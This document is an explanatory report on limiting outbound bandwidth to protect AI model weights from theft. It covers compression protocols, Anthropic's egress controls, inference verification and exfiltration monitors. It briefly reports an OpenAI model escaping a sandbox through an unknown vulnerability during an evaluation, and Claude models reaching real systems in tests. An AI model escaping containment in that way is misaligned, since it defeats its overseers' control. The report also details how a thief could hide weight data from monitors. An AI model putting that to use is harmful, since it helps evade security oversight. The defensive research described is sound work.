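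### Ten yes-or-no answers

The result in the paper's title comes from a protocol modelled on the game Twenty Questions, in which the strong model, Opus, sends no text. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tries to solve a problem and then writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution, such as whether it applied a tax to the right items. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't need to cross the boundary, because an identical copy of Haiku inside it makes the same attempt and produces the same questions. Only the ten answers leave, at one bit each. A full answer from Opus, encoded as tokens, is 270 to 1,800 times larger.

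Rinberg and colleagues tested this on eight sets of problems. They looked at the problems that Haiku first got wrong and Opus, a stronger Claude model, got right, and counted how often Haiku's revised answer was correct. Their main result was that ten bits recovered 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier sets and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But they also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so no information came from Opus.

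| Problems | Number | Recovered when Haiku answers itself | Recovered when Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
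| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus's answers added nine percentage points in geometry, or about five problems, and six points or fewer elsewhere. On two sets, Haiku did better without them. In 31% of the successful recoveries, Opus had answered yes to every question. In another 37%, it had confirmed most of Haiku's steps and corrected one or two misunderstandings, such as whether "10 times more than" in a word problem meant adding ten times the other number. The method should work through corrections like these, so the geometry gain may be real. Some of the other recoveries may have been luck on a second try, since Haiku got 59% of the AIME problems it had already solved wrong when it tried them again.

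Ten bits is also less impressive when the answer fits into ten bits. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Opus could have sent its answer directly and recovered nearly all the problems, whereas the protocol recovered 7%. Rinberg and colleagues make the same point about the multiple-choice questions, whose answers fit into two bits. The protocol is most useful for long answers such as programs, where Opus added 1.5 points.

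Recovery on the Python problems rose to 51.5% when Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them. The team ran this version to estimate how well a small model might do if it asked better questions. It would not save bandwidth today, because Opus's questions would have to leave the boundary as text.

The main results also gave Opus an advantage it would not have in real use. According to the main text, Opus saw the correct answer while answering the questions, although an appendix describes the same results as relying on Opus's own solution. In a more realistic variant, Opus had only its own solution, and a judging step could end the exchange early. Average recovery across the eight sets, this time including problems that no model had solved at first, fell from 26.6% to 22.0%, compared with 21.9% for Haiku on its own in that variant. Changing how the judge worked widened the gap between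 recovery and Haiku's own score to about two points. Asking 100 questions instead of ten produced small, inconsistent gains.

The protocol can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. On sets other than AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, this happened to up to 11% of the problems that Haiku had already solved. A real service would not know in advance which answers needed correcting, so it would have to weigh these new errors against the ones the protocol fixes.

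All eight sets consist of short, self-contained problems whose answers a program can check. Nobody has tested the protocol on long agent tasks, in which a model edits many files over several hours and each step depends on earlier ones. This is the largest gap in the evidence for a laboratory that wants to limit traffic from its own research agents. Rinberg and colleagues expect quite different results on open-ended work, and warn that errors from lossy compression can compound in later steps.

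### Keeping the two copies identical

Exact compression and the question protocol both rely on two copies of the small model producing the same output on different machines. In practice the outputs often differ slightly, because the probabilities a model computes for the same text can vary with the chips, the software and the other requests the machine is handling. In arithmetic coding, a tiny difference can make the decoder choose a wrong token. It then predicts the rest of the message from the wrong text, so everything after the error may be garbage. Many earlier studies missed the problem because they compressed and decompressed on a single machine.

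A developer can reduce the mismatch by using the same hardware, software and batch sizes on both sides. Rinberg and colleagues also made the coding restart about every 64 tokens, which stops small differences from building up, but they regard the problem as unsolved. The mismatch is easier to handle in the question protocol, because the outer copy can send the questions in if the inner copy cannot reproduce them reliably. Incoming data doesn't count toward the limit, so still only ten bits leave. If that is impossible too, the developer can compress the transcript of the whole exchange. In a test on 90 transcripts, each compressed to about 90 bytes, which is roughly 70 times as much as ten bits but still much less than a full answer.

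### Stricter limits for stronger models

Rinberg and colleagues suggest combining these methods in a layered design, with tighter egress limits on more capable models. The strongest model would have the strictest limit and would at first answer only yes/no questions. A weaker gateway model with a looser limit would ask the questions and write the full text that users see. If the questions did not produce a good enough answer, the strongest model could send a succinct rewrite or, if that also fell short, its exact words in compressed form. Its average traffic would depend mostly on how often it used these two fallbacks, which the paper does not estimate.

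The design depends on text being easier to compress than weights, which is generally true, although researchers are also looking for ways to shrink stolen weights. The design does not protect against a thief who wants the model's answers more than its weights. Someone with access to the strong model could use the same compression to extract more of its knowledge per bit.

Layering also depends on the gateway model being less dangerous to lose, because its looser limit would let a thief copy its weights sooner. The team concede that if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous, the gateway needs the same strict limit as the model behind it, and layering may add no benefit.

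## Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls

Anthropic began using egress limits about fifteen months after Greenblatt published his proposal. It announced them on 22 May 2025, as it was releasing Claude Opus 4, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). The limits were among more than 100 new controls that Anthropic introduced under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. The standard was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for protecting models as they become more dangerous.

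Anthropic wrote the standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution and said it might turn them off if the model proved less dangerous than feared.

### What the limits were for

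Most of the new security measures followed practices already common at careful companies, but Anthropic described the egress limits as less usual, calling them "preliminary" and "experimental". It said it aimed to make the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of the network would find it very difficult to copy out the weights before anyone noticed. It expected to get there "over time", which implies that the limits of May 2025 were not yet low enough.

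Another new control makes it harder to start copying the weights. To get short-lived access to them, an employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. An intruder who has stolen one employee's account therefore also has to deceive or compromise someone else. The egress limit matters most if the intruder gets around this check, for example by taking over a server that already has the weights in its memory.

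To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and how, and it says this has also helped it detect and respond to attacks. The claim is plausible, because staff can spot an unexplained transfer more easily once they know what the normal ones are for. But Anthropic gave no examples or measurements, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The company also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. It saw the egress limits as a step toward this, since tracing and restricting outgoing data helps prepare for cutting it off.

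### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic did not give a figure for the limits in the announcement, the longer ASL-3 report or its February 2026 risk report. Without one, nobody outside the company can work out how long it would take to copy the weights out, which could be anything from minutes to months.

Anthropic has also not published which data centres and networks the limits cover, whether each site has its own limit, or the results of any test in which someone tried to send a weight-sized file past them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes "network-level restrictions that limit data transfer rates", so the measure appears to cap the speed of transfers, not the total amount of data sent. Anthropic has not said whether the cap is a software setting or a physical limit of the equipment.

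Exceptions to the limit could matter more than the figure. If even one machine that could read the weights were exempt and had a fast connection, a thief who found it could use it to bypass the limit. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, but it was writing about its security controls in general, so these exceptions may have had nothing to do with outgoing traffic.

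It is also unclear whether the egress limits apply at partner companies. Anthropic requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent security controls, and names nine, including audit logs, code review by several people and approval for access. Egress limits are not among the nine, although the wording allows for other controls.

Anthropic has a reason for some of this secrecy. It gives full-time employees and the board the complete text of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with deadlines, but says it removed parts of the public version partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the exact bandwidth limit secret, because a thief who knew it could send data just slowly enough to avoid attracting attention. A rough estimate of how long copying the weights would take, such as "more than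 a month", would help a thief much less and would let outsiders judge whether the limit offers much protection.

### From preliminary limits to blocking by default

Later in 2025, in a pilot report on whether Opus 4 might itself cause serious harm, Anthropic (2025) called its limits on traffic from data centres "strict". It wrote that these limits and the two-person approval gave fairly strong assurance against AI agents that were less skilled than human experts or knew little about its systems. It thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that an agent with a typical technical employee's permissions could get the weights out, but it had no direct evaluations of this. The change from "preliminary" to "strict" may mean that Anthropic had lowered the limits, or only that it had changed its wording. Because Anthropic was assessing a fairly weak AI agent, its judgment is not much of a guide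 to how well the limits would stop a skilled human intruder.

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the specific lists of controls that earlier versions had required at each level. Anthropic had found these lists "overly rigid". The change made little difference to egress limits, which Anthropic had added by choice. The old ASL-3 standard called for encryption, access management and monitoring, among other things, but did not mention egress limits. Under either version, Anthropic could have loosened the limits as long as it still judged the weights to be well protected.

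The February risk report was the first under the new policy. The system cards that accompany Anthropic's model releases focus on what the models can do, while the risk reports also cover security. Anthropic put egress limits first in a list of ten notable controls for the weights. It also gave an example of how staff might catch a theft, in which employees who monitor computing jobs notice one using an unusual amount of outgoing bandwidth. Another control on the list prevents anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. This helps because a copy from one storage account to another might stay on the cloud provider's own network and never pass the equipment that enforces the egress limit.

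In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from 31 August. Anthropic also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. It had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was now worth stealing for well-resourced attackers, and partly because its own use of AI agents had outgrown traditional monitoring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

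Blocking by default restricts where data can go, but it does not limit how much can leave. A thief who takes over an approved destination, or hides data in the traffic to it, can use that connection at full speed unless an egress limit also applies there. Having fewer open connections makes a limit easier to enforce, but the post contains no bandwidth figures, so it is not evidence that Anthropic had tightened the limits themselves.

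Anthropic published the post after several incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. In three of them, a misconfiguration had left another organisation's test environment connected to the internet when Anthropic thought it was not. Anthropic says that its internal security played no part, so these incidents did not test the limits around its weights. But they show how easily a company can be wrong about which connections are open, especially on systems that someone else runs.

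Meanwhile Anthropic had been studying the air-gapped networks that it mentioned in 2025. In May 2026, after initial discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of the project from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on general hardening. By 19 October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much isolation reduced productivity, though it had done little on physical security. It did not publish the size of the reduction, which would be unusually good evidence on whether researchers can work with very little outgoing data.

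Anthropic now plans to run inference systems, the servers that generate a model's answers, in isolated environments "in the near future". These servers will still have to send out answers, so limiting their outbound bandwidth would be as useful as before. A related prototype checks that the outputs of live systems come from a particular set of weights. If such checks become reliable, a thief will find it harder to disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers.

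### Outside checks

Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's initial design for the ASL-3 controls and, according to Anthropic, made important suggestions for improving it. The company also hires penetration testers to attack its systems, and makes some of the resulting certificates available to customers and others. These certificates show that outsiders have examined its security programme, but they are a poor substitute for a published attempt to get a large file past the limits.

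METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed one part of the February risk report using some non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The review did not cover weight theft, but it is a reason not to take the company's other assessments of its own safety on trust. METR is also due to review the summer's incidents. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information, and they would be well placed to check the egress limits if their access extended that far.

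A 2026 breach is limited evidence of how quickly Anthropic notices intruders. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, and used the models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and an egress limit would probably have neither stopped nor exposed the contractors, because they needed only the models' answers.

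### The dispute over cloud providers

The ASL-3 standard required weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. It covered political hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups of similar ability, because Anthropic reasoned that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. Anthropic kept these exclusions in 2026 and acknowledged that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

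The standard also leaves out "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing the new protections.

The exclusions affect how low the limit needs to be. A limit aimed at criminals does not have to make stealing the weights take longer than 122 days, the median time that spies go unnoticed. But the standard covers corporate espionage teams, which have as much reason as a state's spies to stay hidden.

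When Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in hosting Claude, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. Claude's weights sit on servers in many of these companies' data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered its corporate espionage team to take the weights, the team would have physical access to the servers and could alter the access logs. The critic thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Since the standard covers corporate espionage teams, Anthropic would be failing to meet it.

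The critic guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The main complaint was that Anthropic's policy should be accurate as written. An egress limit would do little to prevent such a theft, since the team could carry out disks and might be able to route traffic around the equipment that measures it.

A senior member of Anthropic's security team replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers, but would not discuss particular partnerships. Another Anthropic employee initially answered that the policy excluded this threat because people at partner companies could count as insiders. When the critic objected that nearly everyone would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, the employee explained that they had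 meant people with authorised access to the weights, so the standard still covered threats from cloud staff who could only reach the machines. The employee believed that the weights were highly protected against these staff too, but did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

Another commenter pointed out that being near a server does not let someone read its data. Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot reach customers' data, and an independent security firm found no gaps in that design. The critic responded that people with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating hardware protections. The critic added that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand such attacks, and that most of those measures were not yet standard.

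The critic was right about the wording. The Anthropic employee could not explain, even after asking colleagues, why the company had defined sophisticated insiders as it did, and the February 2026 risk report repeats the definition without clarifying whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. The technical question is still open, because the critic relied on general experience of hardware attacks rather than knowledge of these particular servers, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's assurance without the details it withholds.

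### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies of this kind, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere. Comparing these policies would not reveal which companies cap outgoing traffic, since Anthropic's own standard did not mention the caps it was using. Anthropic described its limits as unusual, which suggests that few other developers had them in May 2025, but Anthropic may not know what its competitors do in private.

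OpenAI has disclosed that during a 2026 evaluation, its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Anthropic cited the escape as a reason to harden its own sandboxes. OpenAI's sandbox was meant to contain the models' actions rather than protect a file, but an egress limit enforced by software could fail in the same way. The incident strengthens Greenblatt's case for cables that physically cannot carry the weights out quickly.

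## Experiments on smaller stolen copies and hidden traffic

The copy times so far assume that a thief sends the weight file at its original size and uses a guessed share of the outgoing traffic. Researchers have tested both assumptions since late 2025. Work on compression suggests that a thief could send much less than the full file, which would shorten the copy time. Other work suggests that a defender could lengthen it by checking models' answers, which could cut the thief's share of traffic to below 1%.

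### How small a stolen copy could be

A thief can compress a model further than its developer would, because the thief doesn't need the copy to run quickly or work straight away and can repair the damage later with more training. In January 2026, researchers supported by MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, reported that this approach could make a stolen copy 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of ability.

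The evidence for the lower figure is much better. The team compressed two small open Qwen2 models, repaired them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per parameter after compression | Times smaller than at 16 bits | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
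| 1.5 billion | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The claim of 16-fold compression looks fair for the smaller model, which lost 1.6 points when it was 14 times smaller and 8 points when it was 28 times smaller. The larger model lost 22 points, about half of its advantage over guessing, when it was only 11 times smaller. But it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to shrink or whether more training would have fixed the loss.

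MMLU mostly tests whether a model remembers facts. A thief who steals a frontier model probably wants it for long programming or research tasks, and nobody has published a test of whether those skills survive compression. The damage may be greater than the MMLU scores indicate. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, though its MMLU score hardly changed.

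The 100-times compression figure comes from Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The team measured the average difference between its original and compressed weights, which stayed small even at 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160 times smaller than the original. They lacked the computing resources to fully test what the compressed model could do. A small average error is weak evidence that the model kept its abilities, because some weights matter far more than others. I would treat 100-times compression as possible but undemonstrated.

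All these multiples are relative to a file with 16 bits per parameter, but many developers already store their weights at lower precision. Kimi K2 Thinking's 594 GB file, for example, would take up 125 GB at 1 bit per parameter, a reduction by a factor of less than 5. A 2 TB file stored at 8 bits would shrink by a factor of 8, so a factor of 16 is a cautious assumption for a developer that already uses low precision.

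If the thief's copy is 16 times smaller, the egress limit that would protect a 2 TB file from the median spy has to fall from about 16 GB a day to about 1 GB a day. The developer can compress its own traffic too, but it usually has to deliver its text intact, whereas a thief can tolerate errors in the weights.

### The chance of finishing unnoticed

The MATS-supported team also used a simple model of the race between thief and defender. Suppose that on each day of the theft the defenders have the same chance, p, of catching the thief, and that copying takes T days. The thief's chance of finishing is then:

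chance of success = (1 − p)^T

At 1 Mbit/s, a 2 TB file takes 185 days to send. With a 1% chance of detection per day, the thief has about a 16% chance of finishing undetected. A copy one-sixteenth the size takes 11.6 days, which raises the thief's chance to 89%. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and detection rates.

| Copy the thief sends | Days at 1 Mbit/s | Chance of success, p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
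|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2 TB | 185 | 83% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 4 times smaller | 46 | 95% | 63% | 9% |
| 8 times smaller | 23 | 98% | 79% | 31% |
| 16 times smaller | 11.6 | 99% | 89% | 55% |

The team assumed a 0.1% daily chance of detection in its estimates, but called the value highly situational. Dwell times, which measure how long intruders go undetected, can be used to choose a rough value. If the daily chance of detection, p, is constant, a value of 1% gives a median dwell time of 69 days. The 14-day median for all intrusions corresponds to about 5% a day, and the 122-day median for spies to about 0.6%. At the rate for spies, a thief would have a 35% chance of sending the full file before being detected and a 94% chance of sending a copy 16 times smaller.

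To bring the thief's chance of success with the smaller copy back down to 16%, the defenders would have to catch 15% of thieves each day instead of 1%, or make the limit 16 times lower.

The weakest part of this model is the constant p, which makes each day's chance of detection independent of earlier days. A defender who cannot see a particular intruder today probably won't see them tomorrow either. Suppose half of all thieves face a 2% daily chance of detection and the other half are invisible. The average chance on the first day is still 1%, but over 185 days 51% of thieves finish, instead of 16% with a constant p, because nearly all of the survivors are invisible. For an 11.6-day theft, the result hardly changes. A constant p therefore makes long copy times look more protective than they may be.

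The model may also overestimate the thief's chances. The researchers acknowledge that it does not raise the chance of detection when the thief becomes more active, even though a tight limit forces the thief to send data around the clock. The model also omits the computing power needed to make the smaller copy on the developer's own machines, which staff might notice.

These two errors push in opposite directions, and nobody has the data to say which is larger. The formula is useful for comparing limits because it shows how quickly protection weakens as the file gets smaller, but its percentages shouldn't be used to decide whether a system is safe.

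### Making the weights harder to steal

The team tried three ways of changing the weights to hinder theft or make it easier to trace. The first was extra training to make a model harder to compress. On a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, this training made the compressed file 3% to 10% larger for the same quality. The gain was noisy and would extend an 11.6-day theft by about a day at most.

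The second was to keep changing the weights without changing what the model computes. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had described this approach, which is related to Greenblatt's neuron shuffling, in 2023. The team concluded that it would not be enough on its own, because an attacker could reverse too many of the changes. Recovering a useful version of one layer took few resources, although recovering a whole model at once was much harder. Adding noise to the weights made the reversal less accurate, but it lowered performance on MMLU by 6%, and the team expected a skilled attacker to get around it.

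The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark like the one Mistral had put in its leaked model. The team's 128-bit mark could record when and where a particular copy had been used, such as the data centre or server. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message.

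The team thought watermarks were the most attractive of the three because they worked and had very little overhead, but did not test them against someone trying to remove them. A watermark also does not change how long the weights take to copy. It could help a developer find out which site was broken into, and perhaps sue a company that used the stolen model, but a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

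The same work makes a more useful recommendation, which is to keep the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, sound or video, and to limit the traffic between them. The boundary around the weights then only has to let text through. Other media give a thief much more traffic to hide in. Under the team's most generous assumptions for the thief, text answers could carry about 600 MB of stolen data a day. Adding images raises this to 31 GB, and adding half an hour of video per user raises it to 23 TB.

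### Checking answers by recomputing them

An intruder who controls the server that runs a model could hide pieces of the weights in answers that still read normally. The simplest defence is a filter that flags strange text, such as strings of numbers or writing that a second language model rates as unlikely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable attacker could get past such filters. It proposes a stricter test, inference verification, which checks whether the answer is the one the model would have written.

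The check works because a chatbot's random choices come from a random seed, so anyone with the same model, question and seed can work out nearly the same answer. The system has four steps:

1. A gateway outside the model's server records each question, each answer and the seed.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random, without letting anyone predict which.
3. It runs the question and answer through a trusted copy of the model, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
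4. It scores how plausible each mismatch is, and staff investigate if there are too many implausible ones.

Recomputing an answer is faster than generating it, because a model normally writes one token at a time, while the verification server already has the complete answer and can process all of it in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed advantage at three to five times. The paper developed the same kind of check to find out whether a company that runs a model for others is using the version it advertises. From 300 tokens, the check could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had switched to a lower-precision copy. A developer could therefore justify the system as a way to catch bugs, even if it never detects a theft.

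As with exact compression, the difficulty is that a model's output varies slightly between machines, even when nobody has tampered with it. This happens because rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token. In their own tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the verifier recomputed them. The remaining tokens usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

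The thief can now hide data only in these harmless differences. To measure how much data they could carry, Rinberg and colleagues generated answers to 500 chatbot questions with four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. For each token, they counted the alternatives the verifier would have accepted and calculated the most information that a choice among them could carry. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was less than 0.5% of what the thief could send without verification, which slows the theft by more than 200 times. If a service sends out 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

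In the copy time formula, verification reduces the thief's share of the limit from 100% to 0.5%. The 0.5% figure has a much firmer basis than the 10% assumed in the earlier tables. It is a ceiling rather than the result of a simulated theft, and Rinberg and colleagues expect that real thieves would usually manage less. But the ceiling applies only to the conditions they measured. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that a stronger attacker could reduce the slowdown to between 60 and 118 times.

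The table combines these estimates with a smaller stolen copy, for a 2 TB file and 1 TB of text a day.

| Defence | Copy time for the full file | Copy time if the file is 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit only | 2 days | 3 hours |
| With verification, 60 times slower | 120 days | 7.5 days |
| With verification, 200 times slower | 400 days | 25 days |

Verification more than offsets compression in both cases. But 25 days is still much shorter than the median time spies stay in a network, so a developer that took the 16-fold figure seriously would also need to reduce its traffic.

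### Conditions for the 200-fold slowdown

It is unclear how well the result would carry over to a large commercial service, because the models in the experiment were small and ran under controlled conditions. When the researchers sent the same question and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, the answers diverged at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machines. More harmless variation gives a thief more room to hide stolen data. Longer prompts also weakened the check slightly in tests with 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

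Developers could reduce the variation with existing software that produces identical results every time on the same hardware, which would let the verifier demand an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect this won't always be practical, because real services mix several types of chip and change their software often. In their tests, using two different graphics processors made small deviations harder to spot.

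Rinberg and colleagues also report the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 10⁻² (1%) in their summary but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in their list of results. A service that writes 1 TB of text a day produces about 250 billion tokens. If it checked them all, it would wrongly flag 2.5 billion a day at the higher rate and 25 million at the lower one.

A defender does not have to check every message. If 1% of messages contain stolen data, checking 460 at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and checking 12,460 gives a 99% chance of including at least 100. A service with 1 TB of daily traffic might send 500 million messages a day, so the larger sample would be 0.0025% of them. The defender may still fail to recognise the stolen data, since each message containing it may look only slightly odd.

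The scheme also depends on the thief not controlling several parts of the system. The verification server must be uncompromised, which is hard to guarantee if the intruder has already broken into the rest of the network. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on separate hardware, maintained by a separate team, or using software from before the break-in. It needs to send little besides a verdict, so a developer could set a very low egress limit on it. The gateway must log every message and reject any that does not answer a real request. The thief must also be unable to influence the seed, because someone who could choose the "random" numbers could encode a message in them.

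Like an egress limit, the scheme does not stop someone from stealing disks or sending signals through the timing of messages. It only works on text that a model has written, so a developer cannot use it to check logs, measurements or files that staff send out. Rinberg and colleagues say that it cannot protect weights on its own, and list it as one of seven kinds of defence, along with encrypted storage, restricted access and a plan for responding to incidents.

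Verification can slow a theft as well as detect it. A developer could hold back an answer that fails the check and generate it again, or slow down the users and machines that produce the most mismatches. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both papers, and the company's prototype for checking that outputs come from a particular set of weights sounds similar. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme in real-world settings, but do not say where.

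### Watching for months without false alarms

Even if each of a verifier's checks has only a small chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one approaches 100% as the checks add up over months. Staff who receive false alarms every day soon learn to ignore them. But if they react only to very obvious mismatches, a patient thief can stay below the threshold indefinitely.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published a solution in October 2026. Their monitor adds up weak evidence from many answers. It first learns from trusted traffic how often a harmless answer contains a suspicious mismatch, meaning one that rounding errors are unlikely to explain. It then keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

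new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 20% and λ is 1. An answer with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the score by 1.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If the traffic is harmless, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If a leak raises the share of answers with a suspicious mismatch to 60%, the score typically grows by about 30% per answer and reaches 200 after about 20 answers.

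The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a score like this has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200 on harmless traffic. The team allowed another 0.5% for the possibility that they had estimated q too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole life of the monitor. The actual system averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, because the defender cannot know in advance which definition will work best.

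Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They used 250 trusted answers to set up the monitor for each model, then drew 1,000 sequences of 250 answers from a separate set. When the simulated attacker did not know the seed, the monitor detected the leak in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms.

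The team compared its method with the earlier per-token test from Rinberg and colleagues, which raised an alarm on nearly every harmless sequence and missed the attackers who did not know the seed. The comparison is a little unfair because Rinberg and colleagues had left developers to decide when flagged tokens should trigger an alarm, and the new team triggered it on the first one. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would produce about ten false flags in 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a test sequence. The result is therefore a good argument for combining evidence across answers, but weaker evidence about the quality of the underlying check.

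Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch, and some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected across all 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, a service that generates 250 billion tokens a day would leak at most 0.94 GB a day, even if an attacker controlled every server and used every answer.

| Size of the weights | Tokens needed for a full copy | Time for a full copy | Time for a copy 16 times smaller |
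|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 533 trillion | 5.8 years | 133 days |
| 5 TB | 1,333 trillion | 15 years | 333 days |
| 10 TB | 2,667 trillion | 29 years | 1.8 years |

A model would probably be obsolete long before a thief finished a full copy at this rate. The smaller copy of the 2 TB file is more worrying because it would take 133 days, only slightly longer than the median time spies stay in a network. A thief who hid data in only a tenth of the answers would need ten times as long.

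The tests were also far shorter than a real theft would be. A leak at 0.03 bits per token would have sent only a few hundred bytes in 250 answers. To steal even the smaller copy of a 2 TB file, a thief would have to stay hidden for hundreds of millions of times as long. More answers should give the monitor more evidence, but only if the leak causes more suspicious mismatches than the model's ordinary variation does. In the tests, between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one mismatch of some kind, depending on the model. For the noisiest models, making the software more consistent may help more than watching for longer.

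The guarantee against false alarms depends on future traffic resembling the traffic used to set up the monitor. If a new chip, a software update or a change in what users ask alters the traffic, the developer has to recalibrate the monitor while the server is known to be clean. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also warn that such slow leaks could still be used to steal small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers.

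## RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard

Monitoring a model's answers slows the theft of weights, but a laboratory still has to decide how much data to let out. RAND (2024) suggested limits of a few per cent of the weight file per year. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a draft network design meant to let research continue under a tight limit. Both groups relied on expert judgement and did not test their recommendations. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists in security and AI, and the Task Force worked with people from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies.

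### Limits for three classes of attacker

RAND matches each of its five security levels to a class of attacker, from amateurs (SL1) to the most capable states carrying out their most important operations (SL5). It recommends limits on outgoing data only at the top three levels.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Typical resources for one operation | Suggested limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
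| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 professionals, several months, $1 million | Under 1% of the size of the weights a year, for staff who run their own code on them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | About 5% a year, over all network connections together |
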